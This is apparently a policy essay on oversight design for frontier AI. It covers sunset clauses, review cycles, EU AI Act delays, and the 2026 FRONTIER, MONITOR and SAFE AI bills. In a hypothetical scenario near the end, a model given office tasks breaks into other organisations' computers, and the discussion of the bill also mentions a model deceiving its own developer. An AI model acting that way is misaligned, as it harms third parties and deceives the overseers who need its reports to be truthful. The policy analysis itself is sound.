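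However, a strict default helps whoever makes the offer, which may be the side that wants looser rules. Suppose a later majority wants 2 and the president wants 6. The president would accept 2 to avoid 10, so a faithful agency at 6 would lose most of its strictness. A default of 6, the original bargain, would prevent this because the president could refuse any change. It would also give the majority in the first example its 6.

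A total ban on new models would also be a weak threat, because everyone would expect Congress to pass a hasty extension. A more believable default would end the regulator's discretion to waive tests. Unless Congress renewed that discretion, every covered model would have to pass all the tests then in force. A captured regulator might already have weakened those tests, so the statute would also need the minimum testing duty described earlier.

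### Fifty years of sunset reviews in US states

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982. By 1990, 12 of the 36 had stopped using the process. A study that McMurtry cites attributed this to the time and money required, intense lobbying, low public participation and disappointment that so few agencies were abolished. South Carolina stopped its reviews in 1998 after finding that they cost far more than they saved, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

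It is hard to say how many states have abandoned sunset laws altogether, because some kept the reviews but dropped the automatic expiry. In 2002, McMurtry counted at least 13 states whose sunset laws were repealed, suspended or inactive. Baugus and Bose count only five outright repeals in *Sunset Legislation in the States* (2015).

Baugus and Bose also collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states from 2005 to 2014. Legislatures ended 104 (21 per cent) of the boards or laws under review. Ohio accounted for 79 of these, mainly because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the rate was about 11 per cent. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended nothing in 48 reviews.

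Baugus and Bose argue that a legislature needs to end only a few agencies to make the others listen. Texas let its dental board expire when the board failed to reach a compromise legislators wanted. One Texas senator said that under the threat of sunset "even the lowliest legislator can have an impact". By contrast, if one small board has drifted, a threat to cut its whole department's budget is hard to believe.

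Because this influence belongs to the current legislature, Gersen concludes that expiry dates reduce bureaucratic drift but increase the risk of coalitional drift.

Texas has the best-known review process, described in the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews each agency, typically every 12 years. Its staff publish a report, the commission holds a public hearing, and the legislature then decides whether to pass a bill that keeps the agency. If no bill passes, the agency has up to a year to close. One of the standard review questions is whether the agency performs duties that its statute does not authorise, which directly checks for mission creep.

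Texas's Sunset Advisory Commission reports in *Impact of Sunset Reviews* that its 603 reviews since 1977 have led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright, and another 54 whose work was moved elsewhere or merged. In 2025, for example, the legislature let the state's lottery commission expire and gave the lottery to the state's licensing department.

Reviews can also repair an outdated mandate. Texas's alcohol laws had barely changed since 1935 when a review in 2018 and 2019 led the state to cut its licence and permit types from 75 to 36.

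The commission estimates that it has brought in $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it since 1985, whereas in 2001 it claimed $42.50. The figure may have fallen because early reviews dealt with the easiest cases, or because the commission changed how it calculates the return. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* similarly reports that economic gains taper off about five years after a state adopts a sunset law. Its main estimate, a 27 per cent rise in income per person within ten years, is implausibly large for a process that often reviews licensing boards. The estimate is much smaller when the researchers leave out states without a good match for comparison.

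Reviews do not always change the agencies that most need it. A survey of Texas agency heads, *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA*, suggests that agencies with influence and outside support can easily resist change. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, complains that special interests use renewal bills to expand government because legislators feel they have to pass those bills.

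A legislature can still defeat a well-organised industry. In 1980 Florida let its regulation of trucking end under its sunset law, even though the state's trucking association fought to keep it, according to a document in the files of the Alaska Legislature. Many trucking companies liked regulation because it limited competition. AI developers would likewise lobby to renew a captured regulator if they liked it. To get rid of a faithful regulator they disliked, they would only have to delay the renewal bill until the agency expired.

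### Does renewal bring better information?

Gersen argues that temporary laws are especially well suited to new risks. Legislators know little when they first act, and a frightened public may push them to overreact. By the renewal date they know more, and the panic may have passed. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest if they will need the same legislators to believe them again in a few years.

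But legislators may ignore what they have learned. Gersen reports that Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on hiring. Yet Congress doesn't renew everything automatically. It let a tax break for legal services expire in 1992, and it debated the USA PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers intensely before renewing most of them in 2006. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical, finding that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

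A temporary law can also distort the evidence of whether it works. Gersen notes that companies may put off costly changes if they expect a law to lapse. A developer that needs two years to secure its computers against theft might do nothing under a three-year AI law. At the renewal hearing, it could then cite the lack of progress as proof that the law doesn't work.

### The lapse of the chemical security programme

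From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme (CFATS) required high-risk chemical plants to protect their stocks from terrorists. Congress had to renew it periodically. According to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023), the House voted 409 to 1 in 2023 to extend it for another two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage before the Senate left for its summer break. The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July.

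One senator can't veto a bill, but the Senate can pass one quickly only if nobody objects. A full debate takes days that Senate leaders often want for other business. If the law had been permanent, Paul's objection would have made no difference.

The programme had still not resumed in September 2026, when GAO's *Chemical Security* described the effects of losing it. It had covered about 3,200 high-risk plants out of roughly 45,000 sites with hazardous chemicals. At the time it ended, the government was continuously checking about 500,000 people with access to these plants against its terrorist watchlist. Plants can't do this themselves because the list is secret. The checks cost the government only about $500,000 a year.

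The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, offers plants voluntary help but can no longer require a security plan or order a plant to fix a weakness. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 financial years because of wider staff cuts in 2025, though a programme with no legal duties is easier to cut. The Department of Homeland Security rejected GAO's recommendation for a voluntary system of watchlist checks.

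Nobody knows how much risk the lapse has added. CISA has not assessed its effect on security and no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO's auditors could readily use. Industry groups and police organisations support bringing the programme back, according to the trade publication 3E. Congress has still not revived it after more than three years.

Congress has kept renewing the fees drug companies pay the FDA. If the fees lapsed, companies would still need the FDA's approval to sell a drug but would probably wait longer for it, so the industry wants them renewed. Congress could give AI developers a similar interest in renewal by making the duty to pass tests permanent and letting only the money for fast testing expire.

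### Ways to make a legislature look again

Congress has at least four ways to force or replace a fresh look at an AI statute.

| Design | If Congress does nothing | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Full expiry | The regulator closes | Opponents only need to block a bill |
| Expiry of some powers | The regulator continues without them | It keeps its duties but cannot enforce them |
| Compulsory review with a vote | The law continues | Legislators may vote without much thought |
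| Automatic updating | The rule changes by a formula | The formula may track the wrong thing |

Full expiry is a poor choice for an AI regulator. Testers would start looking for other jobs a year or more before the expiry date, even if Congress eventually renewed the law. If Congress didn't renew it, the regulator would close while the models still existed.

Letting only some powers expire can be worse than letting them all expire, even though it sounds safer. The lapse of CFATS was a partial expiry, since CISA survived. In the bargaining example, suppose the regulator loses its power to block models but keeps testing them, and this amounts to a strictness of 2. The president wants exactly 2 and will refuse any stricter bill, so the majority gets 2 instead of the 4 it could get under full expiry.

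Expiry is better suited to powers that Congress fears an administration will abuse. The 30-day limit on suspending a model, suggested earlier, is an example. If officials can't justify the suspension, it should end by default. But when Congress fears that officials will neglect a duty, expiry gives officials a lawful way to stop performing it.

A compulsory review keeps the law in force but requires legislators to vote on whether to change it. Gersen describes a similar proposal that Senator Edward Kennedy made in 1979. The president would have sent Congress recommendations on one group of agencies each year, and if the responsible committees did not act within a year, each chamber would have voted on the recommendations directly. In 1978, the Senate had voted 87 to 1 for a general sunset law, but neither plan passed Congress.

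In the bargaining example, a compulsory vote gives the same results as having no sunset, since the agency continues if no bill passes. The vote helps when committees have lost interest or party leaders would rather not schedule a debate, but it does nothing about a president who likes a captured agency. Each chamber can change its own procedures, so a determined majority could still avoid the vote, but it would have to do so openly.

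Congress should also decide who bears the burden of proof in a review. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*, the office that reviews an agency must demonstrate a public need if it recommends keeping the agency. This is the wrong burden for a regulator that exists to prevent rare disasters, since years without a disaster may look like a lack of need. An AI statute should instead make the reviewers justify any proposal to remove a duty.

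The reviewers also need independent evidence. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes that inspectors general periodically check whether major regulations had the costs and benefits that agencies predicted. For AI, the evidence could include how often the regulator found dangers planted to check its work and how long its tests delayed safe models.

A statute can set a threshold that updates automatically, without a new vote. Suppose a statute covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. After five years they will be about a thousand times larger, and a threshold that once covered only the largest models will cover many ordinary ones. Congress could instead cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the largest known one. This would keep the number of covered models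 manageable, though the statute would still need to provide a power to cover smaller models that prove dangerous.

A president may also add expiry dates that Congress never chose. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to put them on many energy regulations. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) explains that existing rules would get one year and new rules no more than five. After public comment, agencies can extend a rule repeatedly, by up to five years each time. Under a similar order, an AI regulator's testing rules could expire because nobody extended them. Congress could prevent this by stating that each rule stays in force until the regulator replaces it through the normal procedure.

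### Europe's timetable

The EU's AI Act does not expire. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers, and report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission can propose amendments, but neither it nor the European Parliament has to act on a report.

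Some of the Commission's powers have a time limit, including its power to change the computing threshold for general-purpose models. They last five years from August 2024, then continue for another five unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object. These powers to adapt the rules therefore cannot lapse through inaction, as they could under an ordinary sunset clause.

Legislators amended the Act before its first full review. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and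 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

The original timetable was a strict default because the duties would have begun if no agreement was reached. But starting them without finished standards looked unworkable even to many people who supported them. As in the example with a lax majority, this helped the side that wanted looser rules and could make the offer. The EU could have reduced the pressure by writing simpler duties to apply if the standards were late.

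The delay had a practical justification, but it also shows that a start date is no safer than an expiry date. It reduced the benefit of preparing for August 2026 and rewarded companies that had waited, so more companies will probably wait when the next deadline approaches. But reopening a law can also strengthen it, and the same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people.

### How often to review an AI statute

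If a developer releases a major model every six months, a five-year review cycle covers ten generations of models, and Texas's usual 12-year cycle would cover 24. On that evidence alone, Congress should review an AI law every year.

However, frequent reviews take up staff time. Baugus and Bose estimate that a review can take from several hundred to several thousand hours of work. Suppose a review takes 3,000 hours and each employee works 1,800 hours a year. An AI regulator with 33 staff would then spend 5 per cent of its working hours on annual reviews, or 1 per cent if it held one every five years.

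Frequent renewal is also dangerous if the law expires unless it is renewed. Suppose every renewal has a 10 per cent chance of failing, close to the share of boards and laws that states outside Ohio ended. Over 20 years, a law that needs renewal every five years would have a 66 per cent chance of surviving all four renewals, while one that needs it every two years would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten.

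Each renewal also draws heavy lobbying. Developers can keep lobbyists in Washington permanently, while a small public interest group may manage one serious campaign every few years. But very long periods between renewals bring little benefit because, as Gersen points out, people treat a law with a distant expiry date as if it were permanent.

Congress could set different review intervals for different parts of the law. The regulator could review its tests and thresholds every six months, within the limits in the statute. Congress could hold a compulsory vote every three years on which harms the law covers and what powers the regulator has. The regulator itself and its basic duty to test should have no expiry date.

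A three-year review cycle is better than a four-year one for an American law. A four-year review would always fall at the same point in a president's term, and if that were the first year, each new administration would get to reshape the law when its own power was greatest. A three-year review would fall in a different year of the term each time.

Congress should have to hold the vote early, within, say, 90 days, if the regulator reports a severe danger outside its mandate or an audit finds that the regulator missed most of the dangers planted in its tests. The auditors should be able to start this process themselves, so that a captured regulator can't avoid a vote by staying silent.

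## What the US proposals of 2026 would build

The FRONTIER Act, the first of three main US bills on frontier AI in 2026, has no expiry date and doesn't require Congress to vote on it again. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

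Two stronger bills appeared soon afterwards. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then released a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

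Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each of the three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. In the table, "silent" means that the July text of the FRONTIER Act has no rule on the point. A question mark means that Hashim and colleagues' comparison leaves the point out, so the bill may well cover it.

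| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Commerce Secretary picks an under secretary; silent on qualifications and dismissal | ? | ? |
| Discretion | Sets minimum contents of developers' safety frameworks | Approves or refuses each model | Sets safety standards; can limit growth in capabilities |
| Procedures | Public comment on rules; reasons and a hearing for emergency orders | ? | ? |
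| Reporting to Congress | Emergency orders within 3 days; yearly incident totals | ? | ? |
| Funding and hiring | Fees to run a register of developers; otherwise silent | ? | ? |
| Conflict rules | For verifiers and auditors; silent on officials | ? | ? |
| Private verifiers | Assess the largest developers | Yes | Government evaluators do the testing |
| Scope | Models above 10²⁶ operations; over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Advanced models | Frontier models, including before internal use |
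| Review dates | Framework rules yearly, thresholds every two years | ? | ? |
| Power to block | Commerce Secretary, for 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Stronger state laws | Barred on three subjects; allowed in the November revision | Allowed | Allowed |

### An office created by a definition

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. That draft would have written CAISI, the government's testing centre, into law under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, let the centre pay technical experts above the ordinary federal pay scale, and given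 it broad powers to charge fees.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, creates its regulator only in the list of definitions, where "Under Secretary" means an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". No other clause sets up the office or gives it a budget, staff or special pay, and the text doesn't mention CAISI. The under secretary may charge large developers only enough to cover the cost of keeping a register of them. Congress could still fund the office through its annual spending bills.

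Unlike the Commerce Department's other under secretaries, this one wouldn't need the Senate's consent, so the Secretary could replace an awkward appointee immediately. But this may also be one of the few senior posts that Congress could shield from dismissal, because *Slaughter* left open the position of officials whom a department head appoints. The July text doesn't include such protection.

The under secretary would have 180 days from the law's passage to issue rules on what developers' safety frameworks must contain, on licensing private verifiers (IVOs), and on what counts as a significant change to a model or a framework. A 60-day public comment period would leave 120 days to find an under secretary, hire staff, draft the rules and answer the comments.

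Missing the deadline would do little harm to the bill's main duty to publish a safety framework, but could nullify its other main duty, independent verification. Large developers would have to publish a framework within a year whatever the under secretary did, because the statute itself lists the contents. But the largest developers would not need an IVO until a year after the under secretary first licensed one that could take on work. If the under secretary never licensed one, the verification requirement would never take effect, even if Congress left the law unchanged.

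Even if everything went to plan and the first licence came three months after the rules, developers could wait 21 months before hiring an IVO, and the first report might take another six. Congress could prevent this delay by setting a date for the first assessments and having CAISI carry them out if no IVO had a licence by then.

### Thresholds that only go up

The July text covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its heavier duties depend on the developer's revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it complies. A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an IVO.

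Because a company must meet both tests, one that spent $12 billion on models but earned almost nothing from them, having used them only for its own research, would count as neither. It would have to report serious incidents and obey emergency orders, but would need no framework, auditor or IVO. This is a strange gap in a bill that otherwise covers developers' internal use of models in detail. Congress could close it by making spending alone enough.

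The under secretary may raise any of these thresholds but not lower them. Under the text, each one should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account improvements in training methods. Such improvements can justify a lower threshold. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a dangerous ability by two thirds each year. After two years, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about a ninth of that, and models with it would fall outside the law. The under secretary would have to review the threshold that year but could only keep it or raise it, and raising it would exempt more models.

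The restriction stops an over-cautious under secretary from extending the law to small companies. But a lax under secretary could raise the spending test for IVOs from $10 billion to $100 billion and exempt nearly everyone. The change would require public comment, written reasons and a further 180 days before it took effect, but no vote in Congress. The developers who benefited would be unlikely to sue.

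The definition of catastrophe also changed between June and July. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the July text requires the deaths or damage to come from a single incident, which the June draft did not. If a model stole $2 million from each of a thousand companies in unrelated attacks, the bill might not count the $2 billion loss. But the July text also added a model deceiving its own developer to the list of incidents that developers must report.

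### Verifiers whom developers choose

An organisation that wants an IVO licence would have to submit a plan for judging developers' safety measures, checking that the developers correct any weaknesses, and keeping its own methods up to date. The under secretary would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant had "demonstrated its independence" from the AI industry. IVOs would also have to disclose their sources of money.

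But each developer would choose its own IVO, and the text doesn't specify who pays. If developers pay, as seems likely, an IVO with only a handful of possible clients would struggle to show that it was strictly independent. The bill's yearly audits have the same problem, although the bill bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result.

The hope of keeping a client gives IVOs a reason not to report a model's weaknesses, but the rules on losing a licence give them a good reason to report every weakness they see. If a model turns out to be less safe than the IVO had judged, the IVO loses its licence unless it had reported the problem, recommended an adequate fix, and can show that the developer failed to make it. Congress's auditors at GAO would report each year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry, which could show which incentive was stronger. GAO would not be required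 to check the under secretary in the same way.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, praised the July bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He looked forward to verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Yet the bill would make an IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless somebody proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Immunity may be necessary to attract verifiers, since one missed danger could otherwise bankrupt them. But it would also leave them with little to fear except the under secretary, who could threaten a strict IVO as easily as a careless one.

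IVOs would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion could pass that test even if it had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be only $10 billion. Most people would want a stricter test. The developer would also probably supply the estimate of the benefits.

A developer that refused to give an IVO access or failed to answer the IVO's report could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The text sets no fine for a developer that replies on time but declines to fix the problem. The under secretary's rules might fill this gap, since they must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". Some in the industry thought even the June draft went too far, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a complaint about its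 "aggressive auditing regime".

### The emergency power

The bill would give its strongest power to the Commerce Secretary. As soon as it became law, the Secretary could order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice.

A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show enough evidence to support the order. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must then issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires new findings. Courts can review final orders but cannot stop provisional ones, except on constitutional claims.

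The July procedure strikes a better balance than Anthropic's draft bill, under which the government would have to persuade a court before acting. Hashim judges that draft much weaker than the July text. The July procedure would also improve on the Commerce Department's unexplained order to Anthropic in June. Under it, the government could have acted just as fast, but Anthropic could have seen the evidence and demanded a ruling within weeks, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

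The text also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could not use export controls for that purpose, though it could still try to use them by claiming a different one, such as keeping a model away from foreign spies.

These safeguards all protect developers from hasty government action, but they don't help the public if the government is reluctant to act. The Secretary never has to issue an order, and only developers have a special route to challenge the Secretary's decisions. The Secretary could also issue an order and then let it lapse. For example, a developer might request a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary might rule on day 40. If the Secretary then does nothing for five days, the order lapses, and the Secretary can't suspend the model again without materially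 different facts. The clause that prevents arbitrary orders also bars any other federal body from acting in the Secretary's place on the same ground.

A smaller clause could discourage the department from publishing its assessment methods. Before making a formal finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using whatever relevant methods the department has published. If it has published none, no assessment is required. Congress should require the department to publish its methods before it makes a formal finding, and keep the exception only for provisional orders.

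### What the November revision changed

The July text barred states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. It left unclear whether existing state laws would survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targeted.

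The June draft had gone further, and its treatment of state laws drew most of the criticism. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework proposed so far for frontier AI, but thought it was harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised its focus on catastrophic risk but told reporters that it "does not justify preempting states' ability" to pass their own safeguards, according to ArcaMax. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* welcomed the narrower July clause because it generally left states free to regulate how people use AI.

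Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this change, which the other two bills share, "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". It may have driven away the bill's Republican co-leader, Obernolte. He is not formally a sponsor of the revision, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The revision still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues report no change to the under secretary's appointment, the missing budget or the one-way threshold, but their comparison is short and could easily have left out such details.

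In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had sent Senate leaders a letter with three minimum demands: binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The revision meets the demand on states and, for the largest developers, much of the demand on audits, but it does not meet the demand for binding government standards, which the letter put at the top.

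State officials are the only public enforcers in these bills whom a president can't dismiss. If a lax under secretary waived a requirement, a state with the same requirement in its own law could still enforce it. Developers may then face several sets of rules, and a state legislature can write bad ones, but state enforcement is the surest protection the revision adds against a president who wants less oversight than Congress does.

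### A licence for each model, or inspectors in the building

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff, who has worried about companies policing themselves, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for "truly independent monitors" inside them. A licensing system gives developers an interest in a capable regulator because a shortage of testers delays their products, whereas the same shortage would not hurt them under the FRONTIER Act.

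It also gives them an interest in quick approval. An overloaded regulator must either delay safe models or approve models it has hardly examined, and developers complain only about the delays. A president could also misuse the system by leaving a disliked company's application unanswered. Unlike an emergency order, a delay requires no findings, so the statute would need a deadline like the one suggested earlier for model releases.

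Hashim and colleagues observe that licensing would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A president can easily drop such a demand, which is a good reason to put it in a statute.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally, and would require models to meet government standards. In a commentary, Khan supports government testing because, with only about five frontier developers, it could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

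Unlike the other two bills, the SAFE draft would also let CAISI require developers to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft's explicit wording should help it meet the test in *West Virginia v. EPA*. But a president who controls CAISI could use different limits to slow one company and spare another. Limits that apply to every developer at the same level of capability would be harder to abuse.

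Celeste Maloy, the draft's Republican sponsor, said it would give companies "clear rules" while leaving room for Utah and other states to add their own. Hashim and colleagues say the draft's greatest weakness is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. The criticism is fair, but by the estimate above, the first independent report under the July FRONTIER text could take longer than that.

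### A finding that somebody wants to hold back

Suppose one of the largest developers plans to release a model in 30 days. An evaluator finds that the model, when given ordinary office tasks, sometimes breaks into other organisations' computers to complete them. A White House official wants the release to go ahead and asks the Commerce Secretary to keep the result quiet until after it.

Under the July FRONTIER text, an IVO would make the discovery. Suppose its last report was favourable and it now thinks the risk is imminent. If everyone used all the time allowed, the timetable would be as follows.

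| Day | What happens | Who learns of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO concludes that the risk is imminent | The IVO |
| 3 | It refers the model to the Commerce Secretary | The Secretary, and state attorneys general who have opted in |
| 7 | It reports that its earlier approval no longer holds | The under secretary, the developer and the same attorneys general |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it will do | Nobody new |
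| 21 | The IVO judges whether that is enough | Nobody new |
| 28 | The developer sends both documents to the under secretary | Nobody new |
| 30 | The developer releases the model | Perhaps the public, in part |

The Secretary can't block the report, because a private body wrote it and the developer received it at the same time as the under secretary. But the Secretary can ignore it, because the text doesn't require an answer to the IVO's referral. Congress hears about orders but not about decisions to take no action, and the yearly incident report, which starts in 2028, contains only anonymous totals.

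The public might not learn much on day 30 either. Developers must publish the IVO's regular six-monthly reports, with sensitive passages removed, but not urgent reports like this one. The report that accompanies a release must cover risk assessments under the developer's own framework, which might not include the IVO's discovery. The developer can't knowingly give a false impression in that report, but can redact passages to protect security.

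That leaves mainly the state attorneys general to raise the alarm. If ten have opted in, and each has an independent 15 per cent chance of understanding the report and raising the matter in public, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one will do so. But they can opt in only under rules that the under secretary doesn't have to write, so they may never get the report. Even if they did, they could sue only over breaches of the bill's reporting and verification duties, and could not stop the release on the grounds that the model was dangerous. Under the November revision, a state with a stronger law of its own might be able to stop it on those grounds.

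Under the MONITOR Act, the developer can't release the model until somebody approves it, so keeping quiet would not be enough. The White House would need either an official to sign an approval that contradicted the IVO's finding or an IVO willing to leave the finding out. A contradictory approval would create two documents for a later investigator to compare. If the law required the regulator to publish its reasons, outsiders might read both within days. Otherwise, they might have to wait until Congress demanded the file, perhaps months after the release.

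Under the SAFE AI Act, a government evaluator would probably make the discovery well before day 0, because testing starts before the company uses the model itself. This would give the developer more time to fix the problem. But the evaluator's superiors answer to the Secretary, who could tell them to withhold the report, and perhaps no outside body would have a copy. The developer would know about the finding and would break the law by releasing a model that failed the government's standards, but a department that had hidden the finding would be unlikely to punish the developer.

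The draft's liability rules would then matter most. They would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. If the model broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue and ask the court to order the developer to produce its test records. The finding might come out a year or two late, but a developer that expected this might delay the release even if the government said nothing. If the liability rules took effect at the same time as most of the bill, they would not help in the first 18 months. The emergency power would already be in force, but it belongs to the Secretary, who in this case is the person under pressure.

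The three designs would work better together. Government evaluators could find the danger early, an IVO could hold a second copy of the evidence, and a licensing rule would keep the developer from benefiting from silence. Congress would still have to require the Secretary to answer an IVO's referral in writing, with copies to the responsible committees. It would also have to settle some conflicts. A developer might argue in court that it can't be liable for a model the government approved, so the statute should say that approval is no defence. And if an IVO is immune from lawsuits, a developer may try to blame the IVO for the harm, leaving the hospital with nobody to claim compensation from.

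Staff who know about a hidden finding need protection too. The June draft covered whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the July text doesn't mention them. An engineer at the developer or a junior assessor at the IVO might be the only person willing to tell a congressional committee about the finding before day 30.

### Getting past a president

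All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless they pass first. Democrats will then control Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, but President Trump will still be able to veto bills. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress has tended to grant less discretion when the other party holds the presidency. Yet the Democratic sponsors would give large powers to a department whose head this president can dismiss. They may think that waiting until 2029 is more dangerous, or that a law has to work under more than one president.

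The veto also limits what the bills' supporters can get. The White House already asks developers for tests and audits, and it has used export controls to stop a release. It keeps that freedom if no bill passes, so a president loses little by vetoing a bill with strict duties to publish, test and explain, and is more likely to sign one that adds powers but few duties.
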